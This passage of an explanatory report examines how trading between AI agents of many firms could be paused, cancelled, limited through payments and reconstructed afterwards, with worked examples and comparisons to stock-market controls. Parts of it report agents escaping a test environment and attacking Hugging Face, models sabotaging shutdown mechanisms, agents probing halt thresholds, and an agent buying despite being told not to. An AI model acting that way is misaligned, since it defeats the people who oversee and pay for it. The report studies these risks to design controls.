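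For marketplaces shared by several firms, Reid and colleagues combine their compulsory delays with a clearance period, a cooling-off time before a deal takes effect. If their monitoring showed too many agents doing the same thing at once, the marketplace would pause or slow them.

Breeden raised a narrower question, whether financial trading needs something like circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She posed it for the Bank of England's simulations to explore, not as a policy.

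Agents could also be stopped through the payment system. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton points out that a few large networks carry most payments and can see and block them. Cutting off access to these networks could therefore act as a kill switch. Writing in a personal capacity, Denton suggests, among other measures, registering the digital wallets that agents control, capping their spending, and preparing powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

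Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop mechanism at every point where someone could halt an agent, and a public emergency power over the infrastructure agents run on.

| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who would act | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered circuit breakers (Tomašev and colleagues) | Unusual activity across the market | The market's software | The busiest agents, then everything non-essential |
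| Delays and clearance periods (Reid and colleagues) | Nothing, since they apply to every deal | The marketplace | Each deal, until its time is up |
| Population monitoring (Reid and colleagues) | Many agents acting alike | The marketplace | Some or all agents in it |
| Market-wide limits (Breeden) | A meltdown caused by faulty AI models | Left open | Trading in a financial market |
| Loss of payment access (Denton) | A high-risk situation | Payment networks, under a regulator or central bank | Agents' payments |
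| Emergency power (Perez) | Evidence of danger | A public authority | Services that agents depend on |

### Thirty-five seconds inside one company

A stop can be very fast when one organization controls everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards for its most advanced models. When OpenAI orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

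Noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than the stop itself. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on an agent that escaped from a training environment. OpenAI's targets from August, as TechSpot describes them, were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If both steps take the full time and the stop takes 35 seconds, the response lasts just over an hour, and the stop is about 1 percent of it.

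No company, regulator or industry body appears to have a control like OpenAI's stop that covers many firms' agents. OpenAI's stop also applies only to its own computers, so it wouldn't cancel an order an agent had already placed with a supplier.

### Slowing every deal down

A compulsory delay works without anyone having to recognize a crisis. In the earlier example, the wholesalers' orders doubled every ten-second round, and their agents used up $100 million in 20 rounds, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The firms needed two hours to respond. With a ten-minute delay on each order, the same 20 rounds would take about 203 minutes, leaving the firms 83 minutes to spare.

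A clearance period can also remove the need for agreement. Suppose that in the paper-cup example every order had a two-hour clearance period, during which either side could withdraw without the other's consent. The mill couldn't cut the board before the period ended. The firms would still discover the mistake after 55 minutes and need 15 minutes to cancel both orders, but they could settle who pays for what later:

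$$M = 120 - (55 + 0 + 15) = 50 \text{ minutes}$$

Without the clearance period, they were 25 minutes too late.

The delay also holds up the vast majority of customers, whose orders are correct. Two hours hardly matter for paper cups needed next month, but someone who needs a hotel room tonight can't wait that long. A marketplace could exempt small purchases, but an agent might then split a large order into small ones, on purpose or by accident. Customers in a hurry might also move to a marketplace with no delay. The extra time helps only if a person or software checks the order before it clears.

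### What would set off a common alarm?

Stock exchanges can halt trading when a share index falls, but commerce between agents has no equivalent index. The warning signs that Tomašev and colleagues list mostly measure unusual activity, which isn't always harmful. On the first day of a big sale, for example, shopping agents might place ten times as many orders as usual because their owners want them to.

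Misunderstood orders wouldn't show up, and higher fees wouldn't do much to prevent them. At one cent per message, an agent that sent 100,000 offers would pay $1,000, but the agent that ordered the paper cups might have paid only a few cents.

False alarms are expensive, and linking marketplaces can make them far more so. Suppose a marketplace's software checks for trouble every minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. Each false alarm stops trading for 15 minutes and costs $25,000 in lost sales. Suppose also that there are 20 such marketplaces and that their false alarms are independent.

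| Rule | False pauses a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| One marketplace pauses on its own alarm | 53 | $1.3 million |
| Each of 20 marketplaces pauses on its own alarm | 53 each | $26 million in total |
| All 20 pause whenever any alarm sounds | 1,051 | $526 million |
| All 20 pause only if three alarms sound in the same minute | Less than one in 1,000 years | Almost nothing |

In the third row, there are 20 times as many alarms and each one stops 20 times as many marketplaces, so the disruption is 400 times that of a single marketplace. Requiring three alarms before a halt solves this if the alarms are independent, but a big sale could set off all 20 at once. It could also delay a necessary halt until the trouble had spread to a third marketplace.

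Agents might also learn where the threshold is. If trading stops at some rate between 1 and 1,000 orders per minute, an agent that can test one rate at a time can find it in about ten tries, because each try can rule out half of the remaining range. Reid and colleagues want the triggers for shared resources hidden from participants, and Tomašev and colleagues would withhold monitoring details from all agents. Changing the threshold at random would make it harder to find.

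An owner can get around a per-agent limit by running many agents. This is a bigger loophole than an agent staying just below the limit, which is still obeying it. Reid and colleagues recount that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents. That is about 88 agents each, so a limit of 100 orders a minute per agent would allow the average owner about 8,800 orders a minute. Limits would need to apply to owners, and the marketplace would have to verify who they are.

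### How many deals must a halt reach?

Agents can deal outside any one marketplace, but a halt doesn't have to stop everything to end a chain reaction. If the loop gain is $g$, a halt has to block more than

$$1 - \frac{1}{g}$$

of the orders for the rounds to start shrinking. When orders double every round, that is half of them. When they grow by 10 percent, blocking a little over 9 percent is enough.

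For example, if a halt blocks 60 percent of the orders in a rush that doubles every round, the gain falls from 2 to 0.8 and the rush dies out. But if half of the blocked orders move to another marketplace, the halt removes only 30 percent, the gain is 1.4, and the rush continues. This calculation assumes that blocked and unblocked agents react to one another equally. It doesn't apply when everyone responds once to the same false report.

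Payment networks could block many of the deals that move to another marketplace, since most marketplaces rely on the same cards and banks. But payment for business purchases often comes after the harm is done, as it might have for the paper cups. If an agent sends a confidential customer list to the wrong firm, there may be no payment to block.

To pause only agents, a network must also be able to recognize them. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's service in Australia already lets the merchant and the banks involved see that an agent made a purchase. But an agent that types its owner's ordinary card number into a website made for people could still look like the owner. Pausing everyone's payments to catch such agents would also stop people from buying groceries.

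Cryptocurrency is another way around the banks. Denton replies that most important economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system, and that agents' owners need regulated firms to exchange crypto for ordinary money. This gives the authorities some control, but if both agents accept crypto, they can finish their deal before anyone tries to cash out.

### Who could give the order?

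Members of an exchange accept its halt rules when they join. A hospital, a furniture factory and a travel agency share no such rules, and their agents may be in different countries. Perez examined 40 laws and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

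The nearest real case is a US national security order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned only on 1 July. An order to one company can thus affect users at many others almost immediately. But this order didn't affect agents running on other developers' models, and a firm could have switched its agents to one of those.

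The order was also controversial. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Pausing agents in commerce would raise the same disagreement over who decides and on what evidence, with many more companies involved.

Private operators have their own reasons to hesitate. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought together the operators of marketplaces, identity services and similar systems to plan a joint halt. They also consider it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one. A marketplace that stops trading for an hour will lose fees and may face claims from sellers, so its managers may wait too long to stop it.

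Denton suggests that central banks could control emergency measures that affect financial stability, while consumer regulators could oversee the registration of agents' wallets. A new authority for AI agents is another option. Splitting the work between central banks and consumer regulators would suit a payment problem better than a faulty chain of factory orders, which might threaten neither financial stability nor consumers.

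Whoever can pause many firms' agents also gains power over those firms. A marketplace that sells its own products could pause rival sellers' agents in the busiest week of the year, or a government could cut off an opponent's payments. An automatic rule that treats all agents equally leaves less room for such abuse, as does a pause that ends after 15 minutes unless a second body extends it. Keeping the thresholds that trigger a pause secret makes them harder to game, but it also makes abuse harder to detect. An independent auditor could see the thresholds in confidence and check each pause afterwards.

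### Leaving deals half finished

A paused share sale leaves the owner with the same shares, but other deals can become more dangerous when they stop. Suppose a pharmacy's agent has ordered insulin and the wholesaler's agent has put it on a refrigerated truck. If a general pause starts before the agents confirm the delivery address, the insulin may spoil. Letting this deal finish would be safer, whereas letting the paper cup order finish causes the loss.

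Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown may cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators have to follow a sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects others. Pausing many firms' agents together would need both a sequence and coordination, and would be harder still because no operator knows every deal in progress. Tomašev and colleagues would address this by tracking every subtask that an agent has passed to others and having a procedure for safely resuming work.

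According to the Bank of England minutes, some members of the AI Consortium had a similar worry about banks, and asked whether a kill switch that shut down one AI system might also hold up payments across the financial system. A halt that delays wages or a hospital's payment for medicine could do more harm than the faulty agents.

The operator could reduce this danger by blocking new commitments while allowing existing deliveries and a list of vital payments to continue. It would have to prepare the list in advance and base it on who receives the money. If agents could label their own payments as vital, a faulty agent could keep paying. Even a good list will miss some cases, such as a small supplier that makes the only spare part for a hospital's ventilators.

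The halt also has to work without the agents' cooperation. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a separate, more realistic test, models resisted shutdown in about 16 percent of cases. A marketplace can avoid this problem by refusing orders instead of telling agents to stop sending them.

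Some agents stop too readily. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. If thousands of firms' agents obeyed a common stop signal, a forged signal could stop them all, so the agents or their platforms would have to verify who sent any stop signal.

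### What could work now

A pause inside one marketplace is feasible today. The operator already receives the orders and can write the pause into its terms of use, so it wouldn't need to ask each firm's permission during a crisis. It would need a plan for reopening, such as letting agents back at random times, because it can't hold an exchange's reopening auction for 500 different office chairs. If 10,000 agents are waiting, spreading their return over 20 minutes would let in about 500 a minute.

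A payment network could similarly hold payments it knows come from agents while people continue to use their cards. Visa and Stripe, like Mastercard, have launched agent payment services, and Breeden said the Bank of England is leading work on new British retail payment infrastructure that will support agents. It would probably be easier to design a pause into that infrastructure than to add one once millions of agents depend on it.

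Short-lived digital credentials could extend a halt beyond one marketplace. If agents had to renew their credentials every ten minutes, an issuer could shut out every agent within ten minutes by stopping renewals, without contacting each business that deals with them. This would work only if those businesses refused agents with expired credentials. Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards exist but no widely trusted issuer does, and that frequent renewal is awkward for agents that run for a long time.

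Several large operators could also agree on emergency contacts, a common warning signal and regular drills, much as computer security teams already coordinate their responses to attacks. This requires no new technology, and each operator could still make the final decision on whether to pause its own marketplace. The drills would show how long the operators take to agree on a pause.

A halt covering every sector and country is still only an idea, as is one for agents that deal directly on the open web, where there may be no marketplace to block further orders. Reid and colleagues argue that shared circuit breakers are easier to build while these environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add once large numbers of agents operate in them.

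## Can a deal between agents be stopped before it is final?

A firm can get out of one deal without pausing every agent in the market, as long as its counterparty's software stops work on that deal. The protocols that agents use to order and pay often let a buyer ask the seller to stop, but few require the seller to comply. A buyer has more control over its own agent's permission to spend, but the agent may still be able to use that permission for minutes or hours after the buyer withdraws it.

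### One purchase and five protocols

In a hypothetical example, a hotel's agent orders 60 mattresses at $400 each, for a total of $24,000. The manufacturer's agent accepts the order and books a truck with a freight company.

The two agents could deal with each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for agents that can't see each other's inner workings. The manufacturer's agent could book the truck through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools such as a booking system. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements of what an agent may buy and spend. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025, handles checkout at a merchant. The crypto company Coinbase launched x402, which lets programs pay for things on the web in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually aim to stay worth one dollar. Some of these protocols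 overlap, so no purchase would need all five.

| Protocol | Who can try to stop the deal | Does the other side have to comply? | What happens to work already passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | The hotel's agent, by cancelling the task | No, it only has to try | The manufacturer has to cancel the truck separately |
| MCP | The manufacturer's agent, by cancelling its booking request | Not always | The freight company has to call back its driver |
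| AP2 | The hotel, by not signing or by letting a permission expire | Whoever checks the permission should reject it | AP2 covers only the permission |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The hotel's agent, by cancelling the checkout | Yes, until the checkout is complete | The merchant's own cancellation policy applies |
| x402 | The hotel's agent, by not signing | Nobody can collect an unsigned payment | A payment that has gone through stays final |

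### Cancelling an order

A2A divides work into tasks. A task can be under way or waiting for something from the client, here the hotel's agent, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the hotel's agent asks to cancel a task, the manufacturer's agent must try, but "success is not guaranteed", because the task may already have ended or reached a stage where the manufacturer's software doesn't support cancellation.

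Disconnecting an agent doesn't stop an order it has placed through A2A, because the task continues whether or not the client stays connected. Under MCP, by contrast, the server must treat a client's disconnection over the web as a cancellation (Model Context Protocol, *Cancellation*, 2026). A manager who disconnects an agent in response to a fault would therefore cancel its ordinary tool requests but leave its orders with other firms running.

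The hotel also can't cancel the truck. An A2A cancellation applies to one task, and a client can see only the tasks it has permission to view. The truck booking is between the manufacturer and the freight company, so the manufacturer's agent has to send a second cancellation. If a chain has three such links and each passes on a cancellation nine times in ten, the cancellation reaches the end only 73 percent of the time.

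Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem inside a single firm, where agents keep running unnoticed after the firm has shut down the agent that launched them. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically to every agent further down the chain, and that agents have a limited lifespan in case the signal fails. A firm can impose both rules on its own agents, but when the next agent belongs to someone else, it can only ask for them or write them into a contract.

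The easiest time to stop the deal is while the manufacturer's agent is waiting for an answer. An A2A task can pause to request more input and continue once the client replies. If the firms agree that the manufacturer's agent must pause for input before production starts, the hotel can hold up the deal by not answering. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar step, in which both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits. The owners can review these acknowledgements, and software can check them for differences. The firms also need to agree on how long to wait, or an unanswered question could tie up the manufacturer's schedule indefinitely.

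### When the cancellation comes too late

An agent can cancel a request after the other side has completed it but before the result arrives. Suppose the manufacturer's agent cancels the truck just after the freight company's server finishes the booking. Under MCP, the client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. This is harmless for a weather forecast, but here the ignored response is the booking confirmation, so the manufacturer's agent treats the truck as cancelled when it is on its way.

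An agent may cancel a request even when nobody wants to stop the deal. Under MCP, requests should have a time limit, and the client should cancel a request when its time runs out. If a freight company's server is slow, the agent may cancel and try again, then end up with two trucks because the first booking went through anyway. Sending the same unique order number with both requests prevents this if the freight company's system recognizes the second as a repeat. A2A messages have IDs that agents may use to detect duplicates, but the protocol doesn't require agents to do so.

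The rule for longer jobs is even looser. The July 2026 revision of MCP moved them into a separate extension, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server decides whether to handle each request as a task. If it does, it must acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop working. The acknowledgement is empty, so the client can't tell from it whether the server will stop. The client may also delete its records of the task immediately and stop checking on it. That would be a mistake for a purchase, because the task could still be completed.

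Such weak rules are reasonable because a server could not always fulfil a strict duty to stop. It can't recall an email or put cut fabric back together. A duty to stop fits better in the contract between the firms. For example, the manufacturer could allow free cancellation until it cuts the fabric and charge for materials afterwards. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces and other shared environments set cancellation periods for high-value commitments and name who will resolve disputes.

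### What a signed payment allows

The hotel can also stop a purchase by limiting what its agent may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked permissions called mandates, one for what the agent buys and one for the payment. Each has an open and a closed stage. An open mandate sets the hotel's conditions, such as a maximum of 60 mattresses at up to $400 each. A closed mandate approves a single order.

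People may not see the closed mandate before it takes effect. According to a guide to the current version by the stablecoin company Eco, the agent signs it with its own key instead of going back to the user. The companies that check the payment then compare it with every condition in the open mandate. An order for 61 mattresses should fail, but an order for 60 mattresses of the wrong size would pass unless the hotel had specified the size.

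According to Eco, an open mandate should have the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. If negotiations take three days, the mandate has to last three days or someone has to renew it. The hotel's signature from Monday can't show that it still agrees on Wednesday. The *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, criticized AP2's first version because removing an agent from the approved list required a manual update at every payment processor. BIAN was promoting its own control system, and its criticism applies to the older version of AP2.

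Mandates also protect a deal only if both sides use them. In UCP, a shopping protocol that can include AP2 mandates, they are active only if both the business and the shopping platform support them. AP2 doesn't move money, so a bank or card company can still decline the payment. If the purchase goes through, the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the buyer a clearer right to stop a deal. The buyer's agent opens a checkout with the merchant and can cancel it until it is complete. The agent pays with a token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Card payments often leave another chance to stop the deal after checkout, because many merchants first reserve the money and collect it only when they ship. Until then, the merchant can release the money, but the buyer can't force it to.

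Payments through x402 leave the least time to intervene. A website answers the agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment for that amount, and the seller or a payment service submits it to a blockchain, usually within seconds. With USDC, a widely used dollar stablecoin, the payer can cancel a signed payment only if the cancellation reaches the blockchain before the payment does. Once the payment has gone through, getting the money back depends on the recipient.

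The practical control is a limit in the agent's wallet that blocks it from signing a payment. A single five-cent payment for a freight quote is hardly worth stopping, but an agent that made 1,000 of them a minute would spend $3,000 an hour.

### Permission that outlives its withdrawal

Withdrawing an agent's permission often takes effect late. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent whose user tells it to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, under a general permission that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees valid permission because the company that runs the agent never passed on the instruction not to buy.

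The agent proves its permission with an access token, a piece of data that the shop's system accepts. Many tokens list what the holder may do and when the token expires, and carry the issuer's digital signature. The shop can check the signature and the date in a fraction of a second without contacting anyone. But the token doesn't change when the owner withdraws the permission, so the shop keeps accepting it until it expires. If the shop asked the issuer before every purchase, it would find out that the permission had been withdrawn, but agents couldn't buy anything while the issuer's system was down.

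The buyer's own agent may also have outdated information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent buying server hardware closed a deal under an old $20,000 limit after maintenance problems had stretched the negotiation over several days. The seller's agent had no reason to object, so the buyer's only recourse was the marketplace's dispute process.

The agent never rechecked its limit, so a faster network wouldn't have helped. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at every important action, especially after a delay or handoff, and interrupting running agents when their permissions change.

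Even a check just before the deal leaves a small gap. If the agent checks its limit at noon and the company lowers the limit a second later, before the agent commits, the deal can still exceed the new limit. To close this gap, the system that holds the limit has to approve the amount and record the commitment in a single step, much as a bank checks a balance as it deducts a withdrawal.

The most that an agent can spend after something goes wrong is roughly

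$$E = r \times (T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{token}})$$

where $r$ is the rate of spending, $T_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until someone notices and withdraws the permission, and $T_{\text{token}}$ is the time the token still has to run. In the margin $M$, notice time belongs to $T_{\text{detect}}$ and the remaining token life to $T_{\text{halt}}$. An agent that makes 20 purchases a minute at $50 each spends $1,000 a minute:

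| Time left on the token | Someone notices at once | Someone notices after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| 5 minutes | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| 30 seconds | $500 | $30,500 |

Shortening the token's life from an hour to five minutes saves up to $55,000. Eliminating the last five minutes would save up to another $5,000, but the firm would save $10,000 by noticing ten minutes earlier.

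These figures are upper limits. If a token lasts an hour and the firm withdraws the permission at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average. If the payment service enforced a daily budget of $3,000, that would cap the loss at $3,000, however long the token lasts. Without such a cap, the firm in the $35,000 case would have 700 orders to cancel, possibly with hundreds of sellers.

Short-lived tokens also have a drawback. An agent with five-minute tokens has to renew its permission 288 times a day, and if the issuer's system fails, every agent that relies on it stops working within five minutes. That may be acceptable for routine shopping, but it could be dangerous for an agent that orders a hospital's medicine.

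Shared security signals can shorten the gap without such frequent renewals. A framework from the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, lets an issuer notify other services when it ends a session or a credential changes. A shop that receives the message can reject a token that hasn't expired. If the message takes 30 seconds to arrive and take effect, the agent in the table can spend at most $500 after the firm withdraws its permission, even if the token has an hour left.

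This works only at shops that subscribe to the messages and act on them. Suppose that shops with 90 percent of the agent's spending do so, and the other shops accept the token for the full hour. The exposure is then

$$0.9 \times \$500 + 0.1 \times \$60{,}000 = \$6{,}450$$

Almost all of the exposure comes from the shops that don't subscribe. A persistent agent might respond to each refusal by trying another shop. All of its spending could then move to the non-subscribing shops, which would bring the exposure back to nearly $60,000.

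### Undoing several steps together

Stopping a deal is harder when it has several parts that are useful only together. The hotel has no use for a truck without mattresses. Databases have long handled this with a method called two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator asks every participant to prepare. The manufacturer tries to reserve production time, the freight company a truck and the bank the money, and each answers yes or no. In the second phase, the coordinator tells them all to commit if everyone answered yes. Otherwise, they release what they reserved.

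Stopping the deal before the second phase wastes little, because nobody has cut fabric or sent a truck. But a participant that has agreed can't back out on its own. If the coordinator's system then crashes, the truck stays reserved until the system recovers. An administrator can resolve this within one company, but in a deal between companies, the freight company would be letting an outsider's software control when it can use its own truck.

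Such holds can quickly use up a firm's capacity. Suppose a freight company has 20 trucks and each request reserves one for 30 minutes. At 40 requests an hour, the number of trucks on hold would average

$$40 \times 0.5 = 20$$

so the whole fleet could be on hold without making a single delivery. This could happen simply because buyers' agents ask several freight companies at once and choose one. A competitor could also do it on purpose.

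Airlines already offer holds on seats that expire after a set time. An expiry time limits the cost of a hold, but it also weakens the guarantee, since the hold on the truck may run out just as the manufacturer starts production.

A saga avoids long holds. The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the method in 1987 for database operations that take a long time. Each participant completes its step immediately, and almost every step has another step that compensates for it. If something fails later, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For the mattresses, the steps might look like this:

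| Step | Compensating step | What the compensation can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel pays a $4,800 deposit | The manufacturer refunds it | The days without the money |
| The manufacturer books a truck | It cancels the booking | A $150 fee, and any customer the freight company turned away |
| The manufacturer cuts the fabric | None | The fabric |

The step that nobody can compensate for should come last, after every check that might stop the deal. If no truck is available, the firms can still refund the deposit as long as nobody has cut the fabric. In the paper-cup example, the mill cut the board before anyone had compared the order with what the cafés needed.

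Even a good compensating step may not undo everything. While the order was active, the manufacturer's agent might have bought extra foam, and cancelling the mattresses wouldn't cancel the foam unless its supplier was part of the same saga. Sending someone a confidential customer list has no real compensating step, because people who have read the list still know what was in it after they promise to delete it. A compensating step can also fail, for instance if the manufacturer disputes the refund. A person then has to take over.

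Escrow protects the money while the deal is unfinished. The hotel pays a third party, which passes the money to the manufacturer when the mattresses arrive and returns it if they don't. Both firms accept these conditions in advance, so they don't have to agree on a refund during a dispute. The delay is fairly cheap. If the manufacturer borrows at 8 percent a year, waiting two weeks for its $24,000 costs it about $74.

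The conditions for releasing the money are harder to get right. A delivery scan can prove that 60 boxes arrived, but someone has to judge whether the mattresses are good enough. Escrow doesn't bring back the cut fabric either, although part of the money could pay for it if the firms agreed to that beforehand.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes building rollbacks into the systems around agents, so that people could void or undo an agent's actions, for example after a malfunction. Because these tools would be outside the agent, they wouldn't depend on a faulty agent to repair its own mistake. In a deal between firms, however, each participant would still have to accept the instruction to roll back, and somebody would have to pay for work already done.

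Easy rollbacks could also change how agents buy. If cancelling is free, the hotel's agent could order the same mattresses from five manufacturers and cancel four of the orders once it knows who can deliver first. Each manufacturer would reserve production time for an order with only a one-in-five chance of going ahead. A cancellation fee close to the seller's cost would discourage this. At $150 per order, cancelling a mistaken $24,000 purchase would still be well worth it, but cancelling the four spare orders would cost the hotel $600.

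## Who can reconstruct what happened across firms?

When a deal between several firms' agents goes wrong, usually nobody can reconstruct all of it, because each firm's records cover only its own part. A marketplace can reconstruct deals that it hosts from start to finish. American regulators can reconstruct share trading, but their system took from 2010 to 2024 to propose, plan and build.

### Three accurate records

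In an August 2026 Fortune article, Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The customer disputes the charge. The retailer shows that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

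Luitel lists five things that a usable chain of evidence needs:

1. A verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent at that time, and the task.
2. Limits specific to that task.
3. A verifiable link between the steps of the transaction at different companies.
4. A check before each action.
5. Records in which later changes can be detected.

For the shirt, the limits might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve them before the agent started. An investigator could later compare the limits with the user's original words to see whether the provider had translated the request wrongly. The check before each action could also prevent the purchase, because the retailer's software would read the limits at checkout and refuse the order.

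Reconstructing a more serious incident in July 2026 also required accounts from more than one company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The evaluator METR then found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's own logs almost certainly did not contain those messages.

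### Joining the records

Firms can create a joint audit trail without sharing a database if each keeps records that an investigator can match later. In the mattress example, the hotel's agent would attach a random reference to its order, and the manufacturer's agent would copy the reference onto its truck booking. If the truck went to the wrong city, an investigator could ask all three firms for everything filed under that reference. Each record should also name the message that prompted it, so that the investigator can put the steps in order even if the firms' clocks aren't synchronized.

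Knowing the reference doesn't authorize an agent to do anything. In Luitel's design, set out in full in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), the provider records the account, the agent and the task in one authorization record and signs it digitally. The reference contains no name or account number, but it should still be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved, because even a random number can link someone's activity across services.

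A firm signs a record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. A manufacturer could sign a record of 60 mattresses leaving the factory when only 50 were on the truck. A faulty agent with access to the key also produces valid signatures. If the provider misread "do not buy" as "buy", the record it signed contains the same mistake.

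Signatures alone don't reveal a missing record either. For that, a firm can chain its records together, using a function $H$ that turns any text into a short fingerprint:

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the $n$th record and $h_{n-1}$ is the fingerprint stored with the record before it. If someone alters or removes the third record, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. The firm could still rewrite its whole log and recompute every fingerprint, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its counterparty. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of records. If the firm never recorded an event, only another firm's records can reveal it.

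### What current standards cover

Software engineers already have a common identifier for linking records of the same request. Trace Context, a web standard, puts this 128-bit identifier in each request's header, along with the identifier of the step that sent the request. OpenTelemetry, a set of open-source tools, records what each program did under the common identifier. Companies mostly use them to find which part of their own system is slow or broken.

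Neither was designed to settle disputes. Trace Context doesn't require a signature, so anyone can send any identifier. A company that receives a request from outside may replace the identifier with a new one, which is a sensible precaution but breaks the chain between firms. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If three firms each kept a random tenth, the complete chain would survive for one deal in 1,000.

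AP2's signed mandates can record the limits and the approval, but Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep this evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

Agent identity is less settled. In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft concept paper on how agents could show what they are allowed to do and for whom, and leave records that others can check. According to Stuff, NIST's proposed first project covers agents working inside organizations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, although NIST may address public-facing agents later. For now, the retailer in the shirt example has no NIST standard for checking whose agent is making a purchase.

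### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest attempt to combine many firms' records is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders for American shares and options. It grew out of regulators' difficulty in explaining the flash crash of May 2010.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the investigation from inside the SEC. The futures regulator assembled the E-mini data in a few weeks because that contract trades on a single market. A dedicated SEC team needed three months to do the same for shares because every exchange had its own formats and databases. Even matching a quoted price to a trade was hard. The team mostly worked minute by minute, after people who knew the data warned that nobody could reconstruct trading to the millisecond.

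The SEC described flaws in the existing records when it explained its new rule in the Federal Register (2012). One customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Sometimes one firm reported sending an order to another firm that had no record of receiving it, and neither corrected the mismatch. About 0.5 percent of each day's events stayed unmatched in the three months to February 2012, and more than twice that share over a 26-month period. These were regulated firms reporting in a common format, so a café chain, a cup maker and a paper mill with no shared rules would probably do worse.

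The SEC proposed the CAT on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, according to the timeline in SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024. SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the original expectations with what happened:

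| | Expected in 2016 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly running cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025, $156 million in the budget for 2026 |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |

The system became expensive mainly because there was so much more to record. At the 2024 volume, the 2026 budget comes to about $1 per million records, compared with an expected $3.80. This doesn't include what brokers spend preparing their reports.

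In the CAT, firms label an order with their own identifiers, and the central system links these into a chain and gives the chain one number. Firms don't need to agree in advance on one reference that travels with the order, but the linking takes time. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and regulators get corrected, linked data six days after the trade.

Privacy has been in dispute throughout. The original plan would have collected investors' social security numbers. Now the broker converts each number into a code, and a separate system converts that code again, so regulators can follow one customer across several brokers without seeing the customer's identity. The SEC later dropped names, addresses and birth years too, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete those already stored. An investigator who wants a name must request it from the broker. The head of the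 American Securities Association, an industry group, still called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

The exchanges and brokers also fought over who should pay for the CAT. A federal appeals court threw out one way of dividing the cost in July 2025, and a separate lawsuit challenges the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and run it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

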